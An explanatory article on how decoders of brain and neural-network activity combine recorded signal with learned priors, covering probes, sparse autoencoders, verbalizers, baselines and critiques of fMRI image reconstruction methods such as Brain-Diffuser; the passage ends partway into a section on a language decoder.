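# Telling what a representation encodes from what its decoder adds

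## What does a decoder add to the signal it reads?

In neuroscience and machine learning, decoding means turning the internal activity of a brain or a neural network into something a person can read, such as a label, a picture or a sentence. Researchers record the activity while the brain or network handles many known inputs. They then train a second system, called the decoder, to predict the input, or some property of it, from the recording.

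A decoder also learns patterns from its training data, such as which objects tend to appear in photographs or which words tend to follow others. Its output therefore mixes what the activity contained with what the decoder would have produced anyway. A sharp picture of a giraffe may depend heavily on the activity or hardly at all, and the picture alone is not enough to tell which.

### What goes in and what comes out

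The input to a decoder is a representation, which here means the internal activity under study. Researchers in different fields disagree about what counts as a representation. In *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) prefer the neutral term "internal state" for whatever the researcher measures.

In human brain studies, the measurement often comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks local changes in blood oxygen. *Natural Image Reconstruction from fMRI Based on Node–Edge Interaction and Multi–Scale Constraint* notes that these changes are an indirect sign of activity in the nearby population of neurons. The scanner gives one number for each voxel, a small block of tissue, so a region's response to a picture is a long list of numbers. An artificial network yields the same kind of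 list more directly. This list, called an activation vector, contains the output of each unit in one layer for one input.

The simplest decoder is a probe, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes as a classifier that learns to read a property of the input from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, or whether a review is favourable. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a label.

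A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the same activity has more than one such decomposition.

*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) describes brain-imaging pipelines that first convert the fMRI pattern into the features of an image model, then use an image generator to render a picture from those features.

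A verbalizer is a language model that receives the activations of another model, the target, and describes them or answers questions about them in sentences. LatentQA, one of the methods in the survey by Barez and colleagues, trains a verbalizer on triplets of activation, question and answer. For example, the target might process an instruction to reply with a touch of "triumphant hubris". The verbalizer then receives the resulting activation and a question about the style of the replies, and the correct answer mentions self-assured victory.

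Decoders differ greatly in how much prior information they contain. A linear probe learns only from the examples its trainer supplies. An image generator or a language model has usually learned from a very large collection of pictures or text before it receives any activation vectors.

### Signal and prior

Probability theory gives a clean way to write down the two contributions. Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011), in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, use *s* for the stimulus, *f(s)* for the features of it that the researcher wants to recover (its edges, say, or its scene category) and *r* for the pattern of activity. Bayes' theorem then gives

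p(f(s) | r) ∝ p(r | f(s)) × p(f(s))

The left side is the posterior, the probability of the features given the activity. The first term on the right is the likelihood, the probability of this activity if those features were present. Researchers estimate it by presenting stimuli and measuring responses, and it has to allow for noise because the same picture evokes a slightly different pattern each time. The last term is the prior, the probability of the features before anyone looks at the activity. It depends only on how common the features are among the stimuli. If the stimuli are natural scenes and the features are edges, for example, the prior is how common each kind of edge is in those scenes. When every feature is equally common, the prior is flat and has no influence on the result.

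A decoder's prior can outweigh the signal it reads, as an invented example shows. Suppose 95% of the street scenes in a training set contain a car and the other 5% contain a tram. A brain region responds to tram scenes with pattern A two thirds of the time and to car scenes with pattern A one third of the time, and with pattern B on the rest. A new scene evokes pattern A, which is twice as likely in a tram scene as in a car scene. Multiplying each object's frequency in the training set by its probability of evoking pattern A gives 0.05 × 2/3, or about 0.033, for the tram and 0.95 × 1/3, or about 0.317, for the car. The tram's posterior probability is its share of the total, about 9.5%.

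The decoder outputs "car", and it does the same on pattern B, where the probability of a tram falls to about 2.6%. So it outputs "car" on every trial, and in scenes like those of the training set it is right 95% of the time. It would be equally accurate without any signal from the scanner. To outweigh the prior and make the decoder output "tram", the signal would have to favour the tram by more than nineteen to one.

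The region does distinguish the two objects. A decoder with a flat prior would answer "tram" to pattern A and "car" to pattern B, and would be right two thirds of the time on either object. On the original mix of scenes it would therefore score 67%, below the 95% scored by the decoder whose answers never depend on the activity. A test set with equal numbers of cars and trams reverses the ranking, to 67% against 50%. The signal's contribution is the change in the tram's probability, which rises from 5% to 9.5% on one pattern and falls to 2.6% on the other. The final label discards this change.

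### Baselines and null inputs

In practice, researchers don't have the likelihood and the prior as separate numbers, so they need an outside comparison. A baseline is a comparison system that lacks the ingredient under test. For the street scenes, an obvious baseline is a rule that always answers "car", which scores 95%, the same as the decoder. A null input leaves the decoder unchanged but replaces its input with something that has no information about the item being scored, such as noise, shuffled activity, or activity from a different trial. If the score stays the same, the activity was not responsible for it. Shirakawa and colleagues, for example, got convincing pictures from shuffled brain data by generating five and keeping the best.

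The right baseline depends on the claim. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) trains classifiers on the internal states of a network that does arithmetic on numbers written in base 8. One target is the remainder when the number is divided by 16. The paper runs the same classifiers on the raw input digits and on a copy of the network with random weights, and finds that such remainders can be decoded without training the network. In base 8, the last two digits already determine the remainder on division by 16. The relevant remainders can also be decoded well above chance from Pythia-160M, a small language model, when its weights are random.

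A different check in the same paper would not have revealed the problem. Classifiers trained on random labels scored at chance on every representation, so they were not merely memorizing. The remainder was decodable from the representation, but this did not show that the network had *learned* it. According to the paper, that claim requires both a random-network baseline and an input-only baseline. Some properties do pass, such as the leading digit of T(n), a function of the number that combines several digit positions. This digit was more decodable from the trained network than from the random one early in training, and its decodability kept rising long after the network had generalized.

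### Three meanings of "encodes"

When a decoder beats its baselines, the result is evidence about the representation, and researchers often report it by writing that the representation "encodes" the property. This can mean at least three things: that some decoder can recover the property, that the property is easy to read out, or that the system uses it.

Recoverability is the weakest criterion. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines encoding by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the property. A property counts as encoded if this amount is above a chosen threshold, and the definition doesn't mention a decoder. The region in the street example has about 0.016 of the 0.29 bits needed to specify the object, so it encodes the object if the threshold is lower than that. *Readout Representation* (2025) includes the decoder in its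 definition. An internal state represents a signal if a given readout method returns that signal from it, whatever caused the state. This definition also needs a condition that the system can tell signals apart, because otherwise a readout that always returned "car" would make every brain state a representation of a car.

Decoding new items better than a proper baseline is good evidence that information is recoverable from the signal. Naselaris and colleagues say that if a decoder predicts a feature significantly better than chance, the voxels must contain some information about it. Failure is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because it may be too localized or too brief for fMRI to pick up. But if recoverability is enough for representation, very little is excluded. Baker and colleagues observe that a person's heart rate would then represent their excitement. Similarly,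 because processing can preserve or destroy information about an input but cannot add any, the retina must contain whatever information about an object's identity the later visual areas get from it.

Many researchers don't count a property as encoded just because some decoder can extract it, since hardly anyone wants to conclude that the retina recognizes faces. Naselaris and colleagues imagine recording retinal activity while a person looks at faces and houses, and finding that a powerful nonlinear classifier can separate the two. The retinal activity contains the information only implicitly. The brain needs several further stages of processing to make the category explicit, and the classifier has done the work of those stages. They recommend linear classifiers for this reason. A linear classifier can only weight and add its inputs, so if it succeeds, the representation already had the property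 in an accessible form.

How easily a property can be read out depends on the reader. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* defines decodability relative to a representation, a permitted family of readouts and a tolerance, so a property may be decodable for a nonlinear family but not for a linear one. Baker and colleagues compare the situation to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only for someone with the key. Researchers conventionally use linear decoding as a rough stand-in for what the next stage of a brain or network could do with the signal. This may be too strict, since single neurons can perform nonlinear operations, and also too generous, since a neuron receives input from only a small fraction of the others, so it cannot weigh them all. Researchers also disagree about how complex a probe should be, and there is an information-theoretic argument for allowing complex ones.

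A property can be easy to decode and still account for little of the representation. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) predicts the representation from known features and measures how much of the variation each kind of feature explains. In the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, a probe could recover phonetic information with non-trivial accuracy, although phonetic features explained a negligible share of the variation. A model tuned for speech recognition showed the same pattern for speaker identity. Naselaris and colleagues had already made the general argument about brains. Any number of feature sets might be decodable from a region, so decoding one perfectly does not show what else the region represents. Only a model that uses features to predict all the activity that is not noise could give a complete list.

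The claim that a property is used is about something else, the downstream system. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* says that a classifier uses a property if forcing that property to a different value changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs. A decoder's success is at most a hint that the property is used. Barez and colleagues mention information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. Hu and colleagues cite a case from human vision in which an object's category can be decoded across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorize what they see.

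Comparing a decoder's output with a person's behaviour gives some evidence that the brain uses the decoded information, and Naselaris and colleagues count this as a real advantage of decoding. Interventions give stronger evidence. For the fusiform face area, a patch of visual cortex that responds to faces, Baker and colleagues point to two findings that a decoder could not have established: electrical stimulation produced face-like percepts, and lesions impaired face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

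### When a prior helps

A prior is useful when the goal is to be right about the world. Someone who wants to know what was in the street should answer "car" in the example above, because two-to-one evidence for a tram doesn't outweigh a nineteen-to-one expectation of a car. Similarly, someone using brain signals to move a robotic arm wants the right movement, regardless of which part of the system supplied it. The answer is misleading only when the question is whether the brain region distinguishes cars from trams. A decoder built to be right about the world can therefore be a poor tool for studying the representation, and a better prior makes this problem harder to notice.

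In an early image reconstruction experiment that Shirakawa and colleagues recount, a decoder trained on 400 random black-and-white patterns in a ten-by-ten grid then reconstructed crosses and letters from brain activity. The grid allows 2<sup>100</sup> possible images, and training on random patterns made a cross no more likely than any other arrangement, so when a cross appeared in the output, it came from the brain activity rather than the decoder's training.

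Photographs are harder to reconstruct because they contain far more detail than fMRI can determine, so the decoder has to supply the rest. In *Bayesian Reconstruction of Natural Images from Human Brain Activity*, Naselaris and colleagues (2009) did this explicitly. Their decoder combined a model of how early visual areas respond to an image's structure, a model of how areas further forward respond to its semantic content, and a prior describing the structure and content of natural images. They reported that the prior substantially affected the quality of the reconstructions. Because the prior was a separate term in the equation, a researcher could flatten or replace it and see how the reconstructions changed.

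Some later work also estimates the likelihood on its own before combining it with a prior. *Fixational Eye Movements Enhance the Precision of Visual Information* does this to reconstruct images from the activity of several hundred cells in the macaque retina. Other decoders learn to map activity to stimulus in one step, without first modelling how stimuli produce activity, which *Decoding the Semantic Content of Natural Movies from Human Brain Activity* calls direct decoding. These decoders still have a prior, but they learn it implicitly from the training data.

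Most decoders used on neural networks combine the signal with a prior. A probe learns how often each label appears in its training data. An SAE is designed to prefer explanations with few active features. In a verbalizer, as in a modern image generator, the prior is spread through billions of weights along with everything else the model has learned. Researchers can't make the prior flat because it isn't a separate term, so they have to infer how much it contributes from how the decoder behaves when they remove the signal.

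## Do images reconstructed from fMRI show what the brain encodes?

In 2023, two groups published pictures reconstructed from fMRI that look like ordinary photographs. When volunteers viewed an airliner on a runway, one group's decoder produced an airliner on a runway, facing the same way. Both groups had connected the brain data to an image generator of the kind that makes pictures from captions, so the photographic finish came from the generator. It is harder to establish how much of the content came from the brain.

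### From brain activity to a picture

Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa (2025), in *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation*, call the two steps of such a pipeline the translator and the generator. The translator passes the generator latent features, the numbers an image network uses internally to describe a picture.

In *Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion*, Ozcelik and VanRullen (2023) built a method of this kind called Brain-Diffuser. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), for which eight people viewed thousands of photographs in a scanner, seeing each photograph up to three times for three seconds at a time. The photographs come from COCO, a public collection of captioned everyday scenes. Ozcelik and VanRullen used the four people who completed every session, with 8,859 photographs for training and 982 for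 testing per person. The response to each photograph was a list of roughly 13,000 to 16,000 voxel values.

Brain-Diffuser first estimates the rough layout of the image. It uses a VDVAE, a many-layered variational autoencoder, which is a network that compresses images into a code and rebuilds them from it. Ozcelik and VanRullen trained a ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to predict 91,168 of the numbers in this code from the voxels. The VDVAE then turns the predicted code into a 64 by 64 pixel image.

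Two more ridge regressions predict CLIP features, one for the photograph and the other for its caption. CLIP is a network trained to give a photograph and its caption similar features. The volunteer never sees a caption, so at test time the second regression must predict the caption features from the volunteer's brain response to the photograph alone.

The last step uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise a little at a time. Ozcelik and VanRullen enlarge the rough picture, add noise to it for 37 steps, and have the model remove the noise, guided by the predicted CLIP features. The output is 512 by 512 pixels.

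Only the three regressions learn from brain data. The VDVAE, CLIP and the diffusion model are pretrained, and their priors affect the reconstruction at several points. The VDVAE has 75 layers, but the regression predicts the code for only the first 31, and the method draws the rest at random from the VDVAE's prior. The final picture also has 64 times as many pixels as the rough guess, and the diffusion model has to fill them in.

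The other method, from *High-resolution image reconstruction with latent diffusion models from human brain activity* (Takagi and Nishimoto, 2023), also used NSD and had a similar design. It used VAE features for the layout, CLIP caption features for the content, and Stable Diffusion as the generator.

### Testing the two methods

Shirakawa and colleagues tested both methods in a 2025 critique in the journal *Neural Networks*. They first ran the methods on NSD. Brain-Diffuser's pictures captured most of the layout and content of the test photographs, as Ozcelik and VanRullen had reported. Takagi and Nishimoto's method did slightly worse than in the original paper but still got the general subject right.

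Shirakawa and colleagues then switched to Deeprecon, which Shen and colleagues collected for a 2019 reconstruction study and designed to keep training and test images apart. It has 1,200 training photographs, 50 test photographs from categories that don't occur in training, and 40 artificial images, including simple shapes. Both methods need captions for training, so Shirakawa's team paid crowd workers to write them.

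On Deeprecon, both methods still produced realistic pictures, but they resembled the test images much less. Even when the volunteer had looked at a simple geometric shape, the output was realistic and very different from the shape. iCNN, an older method from the 2019 study, gave faithful results on both datasets. It predicts the features of VGG19, an object-recognition network, and adjusts an image until its VGG19 features match the predicted ones.

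A shortage of data could explain part of the drop, because Deeprecon has about 8,000 brain samples per person, compared with 30,000 in NSD. iCNN worked despite the same shortage, but Kamitani's laboratory developed iCNN, collected Deeprecon and wrote the critique. The remaining tests use NSD itself.

#### Keeping the best of five

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each test image and presented the one most similar to it. This best-of-N selection, with N equal to five, uses the test image to choose the output, so it can make a decoder look good even when there is no signal. If each of five independent attempts has a one in five chance of resembling the test image by luck, at least one will resemble it 67% of the time.

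In the shuffled-data test mentioned earlier, Shirakawa and colleagues tried this procedure on a null input, made by shuffling each voxel's responses separately across the test images. They first used the shuffled data only for the layout features, and keeping the best of five gave plausible pictures. The pictures were still convincing when they used it for the caption features as well. They present examples but no success rate, so the test shows that selection can produce such pictures from shuffled data, but not how often.

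Ozcelik and VanRullen did not select pictures this way, so the result doesn't count against Brain-Diffuser's published examples. Takagi and Nishimoto changed their procedure in a follow-up report later in 2023, before the critique appeared, where they generated five pictures and showed three chosen at random.

#### Overlap between training and test images

Lucky matches are more likely when the test images fall into only a few categories. Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the CLIP caption features of the NSD photographs on a two-dimensional map and found about 40 clusters, most of them shared by training and test images. A single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis", could describe each cluster.

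They counted the clusters by eye, so the number is approximate. But a direct search for similar images gave the same impression. For many NSD test photographs, it found training photographs with nearly the same subject and composition, whereas the closest matches in Deeprecon looked substantially different.

Kamitani and colleagues warn that large pretrained models such as CLIP may have learned from images similar to those in public brain datasets. NSD's test photographs come from COCO, which is freely available online, so they could have been in the training data of CLIP or the diffusion model.

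#### Finding the exact photograph

With so much overlap, a decoder could do well by identifying only the right cluster, because the generator could then draw a typical giraffe. To test whether the predicted features contained more detail than that, Shirakawa and colleagues compared each prediction with the true features of the test photograph and all 8,859 training photographs. They counted a prediction as correct only if the test photograph was the closest match.

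Chance on this test is about 0.01%. Brain-Diffuser's CLIP features were correct almost 0% of the time. The VGG19 features that iCNN uses were moderately successful at some intermediate layers.

The test is strict, because a prediction that fits a giraffe in a field fails if any training image of a giraffe is slightly closer. Brain-Diffuser's near-zero score is therefore good evidence that its CLIP predictions lacked detail about the particular photograph, but they may still have had the right category.

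#### Leaving out a cluster

Shirakawa and colleagues next tested whether the regression could predict a category it had never been trained on. They removed one cluster from the training data, skiing for example, and gave the regression brain responses to skiing photographs. They checked whether the predicted features were closer to the average skiing photograph than to the average of any other cluster.

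Accuracy dropped substantially for every cluster and was often 0%. The predictions shifted to the clusters that remained in training. A comparison regression, trained on the same number of images but with skiing included, did not have this problem, so the smaller training set wasn't the cause.

#### The recovery check

The last test used no brain data. Shirakawa and colleagues computed the true latent features of a test image and gave them directly to the generator. This recovery check shows the best result the pipeline could achieve if it translated brain activity into latent features perfectly.

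Both caption-guided methods produced pictures of the right subject that did not closely resemble the original, while iCNN came close to it. When the researchers tested Brain-Diffuser's components separately, the VDVAE features produced an image very similar to the original, but the CLIP features did not. So even perfect brain data would have produced a different picture of the same kind of scene.

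A method that passes the recovery check could still be ignoring brain activity, since the check uses no brain data. A strong prior also makes the check easier to pass. Shirakawa and colleagues could recover images from about the 11th of VGG19's 19 layers by adjusting pixels directly, and from the 15th by using a generator trained on natural images. The generator supplied detail that the features alone did not determine.

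They conclude from all these tests that the realistic pictures are largely a combination of classification into trained categories and content added by the generator. They also explain that the pictures are so persuasive because realism was reasonable evidence of accuracy when realistic images were hard to produce. A diffusion model's output looks realistic whether or not it is accurate, so realism is no longer much evidence of accuracy.

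### Output dimension collapse

The regressions failed on new clusters for a reason that follows from their mathematics. Let *X* be the matrix of training responses, with one row for each image, and *Y* the matrix of those images' latent features. Ridge regression with penalty λ finds the weights

W = (XᵀX + λI)<sup>−1</sup> XᵀY

where *I* is the identity matrix. For a new brain response *x*, the predicted features are

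ŷ = Wᵀx = Yᵀ [X (XᵀX + λI)<sup>−1</sup> x]

The expression in square brackets works out to a list of *n* numbers, one for each training image. Calling them *m*<sub>1</sub> to *m*<sub>n</sub>, and the training images' features *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>n</sub>, gives

ŷ = m<sub>1</sub>y<sub>1</sub> + m<sub>2</sub>y<sub>2</sub> + … + m<sub>n</sub>y<sub>n</sub>

The prediction is always a weighted sum of the training images' features, and brain activity affects only the weights. If the training features cover a small part of the feature space, every prediction lies in that part, whatever the person was looking at. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse.

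Suppose a picture has just three features, which measure how much animal, vehicle and food it contains. If the training images are an animal, (1, 0, 0), and a vehicle, (0, 1, 0), then every weighted sum of their features has a zero in the third place. A decoder whose predictions are such sums can never predict food, even if some voxels respond only to food.

But a weighted sum doesn't always restrict what the decoder can predict. Suppose the training images are instead an animal with food, (1, 0, 1), a vehicle with food, (0, 1, 1), and an animal with a vehicle, (1, 1, 0). Adding the first two, subtracting the third and halving the result gives (0, 0, 1), which is food alone. The decoder can predict this kind of picture even though it never appeared in training, because the vectors for the training images span all three dimensions.

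In real datasets, the output can collapse because there are too few training images. With *n* images, the predictions lie in a space of at most *n* dimensions. Brain-Diffuser is trained on 8,859 photographs, but its three regressions predict 91,168, 197,376 and 59,136 numbers for each image.

*Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) calculates how much this shortage matters. For any test image, it finds the weighted sum of the training images' features that comes closest to the test image's true features. No ridge regression can do better than this, even with noise-free brain data. The calculation needs only the images, so researchers can do it before they scan anyone.

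They applied it to Deeprecon, using the iCNN pipeline with ridge regression as the translator. The unavoidable error was 70% of the total error for natural photographs and 40% for artificial images. It grew as they cut the training set from 1,200 images to 150, and it remained large when training and test images shared categories. For Brain-Diffuser's features, it was an even larger share of the total. This supports the suspicion that the poor results on Deeprecon were partly due to the dataset's size rather than its new categories.

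Training images that fall into a few clusters can restrict the output even when there are plenty of them. Brain responses are noisy, so a regression can't learn much about directions in which the training features hardly vary, and its predictions vary little along them. Shirakawa and colleagues simulated this with 500,000 training samples. When the samples came from only a few clusters, the regression never identified a new cluster correctly. As they added clusters while keeping the number of samples fixed, accuracy on new clusters rose until it matched accuracy on the trained ones. The number of clusters needed grew in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. This is encouraging for dataset design, because filling the whole space would take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

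Another way to avoid the restriction is to choose a different set of voxels for each feature. The derivation above assumes that every feature is predicted from the same voxels, and without that assumption the prediction no longer has to be a weighted sum of training features. The original iCNN selects voxels this way, which may be one reason it generalized better. When Otsuka and colleagues compared the two approaches on fMRI data from Deeprecon, though, voxel selection reduced the error only modestly for VGG19 features and not at all for CLIP features. They attribute the small gain mainly to noise in the data.

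### Why pairwise scores stay high

Pairwise identification, the score that most reconstruction studies report, did not reveal the failures on held-out clusters. The researcher compares a reconstruction, or its predicted features, with the correct image and another image from the test set. The decoder scores a point if the correct image is closer, so chance is 50%. In the held-out test by Shirakawa and colleagues, pairwise scores were often above chance even for clusters that the regression never identified correctly.

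They explain this with a simple model. Suppose the test set has *k* equally common categories, and the decoder gets the category right but knows nothing else about the image. The other image in the pair comes from the same category with probability 1/*k*, and the decoder then has to guess, so it is right half the time. Otherwise the image comes from a different category, and the decoder is right with some probability *q*. The expected accuracy is

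Acc = 0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)q

If the decoder can always tell categories apart, *q* is 1. With two categories, the decoder scores 0.25 + 0.5, or 75%. With ten it scores 0.05 + 0.9, or 95%, and with 40, about the number of clusters in NSD, it scores nearly 99%. It can reach all of these scores without any information about what distinguishes one giraffe photograph from another.

The score also depends only on which of the two images is closer to the reconstruction, even if neither is close. If the correct image shows a zebra and the alternative shows a kitchen, a reconstruction of an empty field will probably be scored as correct. A decoder can therefore beat chance without getting the category right, as happened with the held-out clusters.

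### Newer decoders on held-out categories

Some later work does test reconstruction on new categories. For example, *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) trains a decoder on Deeprecon. The most systematic test so far is *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), which compares Brain-Diffuser with two newer decoders, MindEye2 (2024) and Brain-IT (2026), using data from four NSD participants.

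Kim and colleagues used COCO's 12 broad categories, such as animals, vehicles and food. For each category, they removed every photograph containing it from one participant's training data, then tested the decoder on photographs that contained it. They ran an object detector on the reconstructions to measure object recall, the share that contain the object in the original. A reconstruction of a zebra photograph counts only if it contains a zebra. The table compares object recall with a pairwise score based on CLIP features, averaged over participants and categories.

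| Decoder | Pairwise score, category in training | Pairwise score, category removed | Object recall, category in training | Object recall, category removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 91.7% | 82.5% | 33.0% | 7.3% |
| MindEye2 | 93.0% | 83.5% | 44.3% | 9.6% |
| Brain-IT | 95.0% | 91.9% | 49.5% | 31.2% |

Brain-Diffuser and MindEye2 lost more than three quarters of their object recall, while their pairwise scores stayed above 80%. Brain-IT, the newest of these decoders, kept 63% of its recall, so it is not simply repeating the failures of 2023. However, it had help from other people's scans, which it also learns from and in which Kim and colleagues left the category. MindEye2 also learns from such scans but hardly benefited. These figures don't show how Brain-IT would do on a category missing from everyone's data.

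Results from one participant rule out the size of the training set as an explanation. Kim and colleagues trained a version of MindEye2 on that participant's data alone, and its object recall for animals was 46.2%. When they removed 1,934 photographs without animals from the training set, recall was 45.6%. When they instead removed the 1,934 photographs with animals, recall fell to 1.5%, and only 5.4% of the reconstructions contained an animal of any kind. The decoder trained without animal photographs still won 71.8% of its pairwise comparisons on animal photographs.

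The generator could have drawn an animal, since its own training had included plenty of them. It didn't, because the translator had never learned which brain responses should lead to animal features. A generator's prior can make a giraffe look convincing, but the generator's input has to specify a giraffe.

#### Was the information missing from the brain activity?

Kim and colleagues have good evidence that the brain activity contained information about the new category despite these failures. They used an encoder, a model that predicts fMRI responses from images, to generate artificial responses to the photographs they had removed. They added the photographs and artificial responses to the training data and tested the decoders again on the same real brain responses. Object recall rose from 7.3% to 27.3% for Brain-Diffuser, from 9.6% to 28.8% for MindEye2 and from 31.2% to 38.6% for Brain-IT.

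The extra animal pictures could have raised recall just by changing the decoder's prior, so that it drew animals more often without making better use of the brain activity. Kim and colleagues checked this in one participant by pairing the removed photographs with artificial responses to unrelated images. This recovered only 12% of the lost recall, against 64% with the correct pairing. Adding artificial data without the category recovered 2%. The decoder trained with the correct pairing also drew the category where it didn't belong less often than a decoder trained on real responses to it.

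Even an encoder that had never learned from anyone's responses to the category produced training data that recovered 41% of the lost recall in a version of MindEye2 trained from scratch. So the real responses contained information about the category that the original decoders had not extracted.

### What the brain activity does contribute

The critique is compatible with an important result, that these decoders do extract category information from the brain. At test time, a decoder receives only a brain response to a photograph it was not trained on. If it regularly produces a giraffe for giraffe photographs and an airplane for airplane photographs, the difference must come from the response, because the prior is the same in both cases. The control with mismatched responses supports this, since recall recovered only when the decoder was trained on correctly matched responses.

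There is also some evidence that the brain activity carries information beyond the category. VGG19 features had moderate success among 8,860 candidates, which would be very unlikely if the brain activity revealed only the cluster. iCNN's reconstructions of artificial shapes are more persuasive because its training photographs contained no such shapes. Kamitani and colleagues describe these reconstructions as imperfect but reasonably accurate.

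Realistic pictures are a poor guide to how much of this extra information a decoder has used. In a reconstructed street scene, the bus may come from the brain activity while its colour, the number of windows and the buildings behind it come from the diffusion model. Shirakawa and colleagues suggest treating such pictures as illustrations of decoded meaning rather than reconstructions of what a person saw. That seems right for Brain-Diffuser's CLIP stage, which failed the recovery check, but the rough picture from its VDVAE stage may be closer to a reconstruction.

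The distinction matters more when people imagine pictures instead of looking at them. Brain signals are weaker during imagery, so the generator has more to fill in, and nobody can compare the result with the imagined picture. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of this work, accepts the critique's findings on output dimension collapse, inflated pairwise scores and the recovery check. It compares published results for five decoders, whose accuracy, as judged by people choosing between images, was 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined pictures than for seen ones. The review also proposes reporting how much a reconstruction's score depends on the neural signal, which comparing finished pictures cannot show.

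## How much brain signal does a reconstruction use?

A new decoder may produce better pictures than an old one from the same scans because it extracts more from the brain activity, because it has a better image generator, or because it has learned more about the photographs in the dataset. Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these explanations in *BrainBits* by limiting how much of the signal reaches the decoder and measuring how much worse its pictures become.

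### Narrowing the channel

Mayo and colleagues insert a bottleneck that limits how much information passes from the scan to the rest of the decoder. In Brain-Diffuser, a linear map reduces about 14,000 voxel values to *L* weighted sums. A second map predicts the VDVAE and CLIP features from those sums alone, and the generator produces the picture as usual. Training adjusts both maps together to make the predicted features as accurate as possible, so the bottleneck keeps the information most useful for predicting them. Repeating this for different values of *L* gives a curve of picture quality against bottleneck size.

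Two reference scores give the curve a scale. The floor is the score of the same pipeline when it is trained and tested on random numbers from a normal distribution instead of fMRI data. With this null input, the pipeline's output reflects what is typical of the dataset and the generator. The ceiling is the score when the generator receives the true latent features, as in the recovery check.

With only 50 numbers, Brain-Diffuser reached 75% of its full performance on DreamSim, a measure trained to match human judgements of similarity. It reached 95% on CLIP similarity, 100% on SSIM (which compares local structure) and 89% on pixel correlation. The 50 numbers were partly redundant, since about 16 independent directions accounted for 95% of their variance, compared with 2,257 for the original fMRI data. Takagi and Nishimoto's method showed a similar trend.

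How much these percentages mean depends on each metric's floor and ceiling. CLIP similarity ranges from about 0.48 when the decoder is given noise to 0.88 when it is given the true features, so a decoder without any brain data gets more than half of the best possible score. SSIM ranges only from 0.15 to 0.3. DreamSim has a wider range, from 0.15 to 0.75, and the narrowed decoder lost a quarter of its DreamSim performance.

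Mayo and colleagues also found that small bottlenecks let through most of the recoverable information about brightness, contrast and edge strength, but information about the class of the largest object kept increasing as the bottleneck widened. They conclude that these methods use relatively little of the neural recordings and that many of the details in the reconstructions come from the generator's prior.

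### What fifty numbers can carry

The number of dimensions in a bottleneck does not determine how much information passes through it. In computer memory, fifty 32-bit numbers take up 1,600 bits, though noise makes most of that capacity useless. If the signal and the noise in each number both follow normal distributions, the number carries

½ log<sub>2</sub>(1 + S/N) bits

where *S* and *N* are the variances of the signal and the noise. When the two are equal, this is half a bit. Fifty independent numbers would then carry 25 bits, enough in principle to pick out one picture from 33 million. Sixteen would carry 8 bits, enough for one in 256, which is too few to identify one of the 982 test photographs. So "50 dimensions" could mean a great deal of information or very little. A channel that passed only codes from a fixed list would set a limit in bits, and Mayo and colleagues intend to try one.

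Each of the 50 numbers in the bottleneck can pool thousands of the 14,000 voxels, which averages out some of their noise, so the decoder is not limited to 50 voxels. The bottleneck is trained to keep the mixtures of voxels that predict the latent features and discard everything else, including noise and possibly information about the picture that those features leave out. The curve therefore measures how many dimensions the feature prediction needs, which may be far fewer than the brain uses to respond to the picture.

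Comparing 16 with 2,257 has a similar problem, because noise that varies independently from voxel to voxel adds directions to the fMRI data. If only 20 directions in a scan responded reliably to pictures, a decoder that used 16 of them would use most of the available signal.

Mayo and colleagues retrain the pipeline on noise, so the noise baseline already includes anything the pipeline can learn from the target features alone. A score reliably above that baseline must come from the pairing of pictures with brain responses. The ceiling, which is the score the generator reaches when given the true features, shows how much the generator loses. If the ceiling is only 0.3 on SSIM, a decoder that levels off near 0.3 may have reached the generator's limit without using all the information in the scan.

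Neither reference point converts dimensions into bits or shows how much usable signal the scan contained. Researchers would need to estimate that signal separately, for example from how well one response to a photograph predicts another response to the same photograph.

There is evidence that decoders leave usable signal unused. Kim and colleagues recovered objects from the same brain responses after improving the training data. *RAG-Audio* (2026) describes a similar loss in reconstructing music. The features decoded from brain activity contained recoverable information about the clip, but a generator working directly from them retained little of it. *RAG-Audio* calls this prior domination and counters it by starting the generator from the most similar training clip instead of from random noise.

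The shape of the curve can also mislead. *MoRE-Brain* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the bottleneck test to its own decoder and two others, MindEye2 and MindBridge. With random input, MindEye2's predicted CLIP features still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the correct ones, and changing the bottleneck's size hardly affected that score. Wei and colleagues suspect that MindEye2 has learned to predict features that are plausible for any photograph. A high cosine similarity doesn't require much information about the individual picture. If the feature vectors of all photographs shared a component that made up 64% of their squared length, a decoder that always predicted that component would score √0.64, or 0.8.

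Their own decoder deteriorated more as the bottleneck narrowed, which they interpret as a sign that it relies more on fMRI. That is plausible, but a decoder that spread the same information over more dimensions would also deteriorate more.

### A language decoder under the same test

Mayo and colleagues also tested a decoder that Tang and colleagues published in 2023. It produces continuous text from fMRI recordings of people listening to speech, imagining speech or watching a film. A language model proposes possible next words, an encoding model predicts the brain activity each would evoke, and the decoder keeps the words whose predicted activity best matches the recording. The language model supplies the prior, and the encoding model supplies the likelihood.

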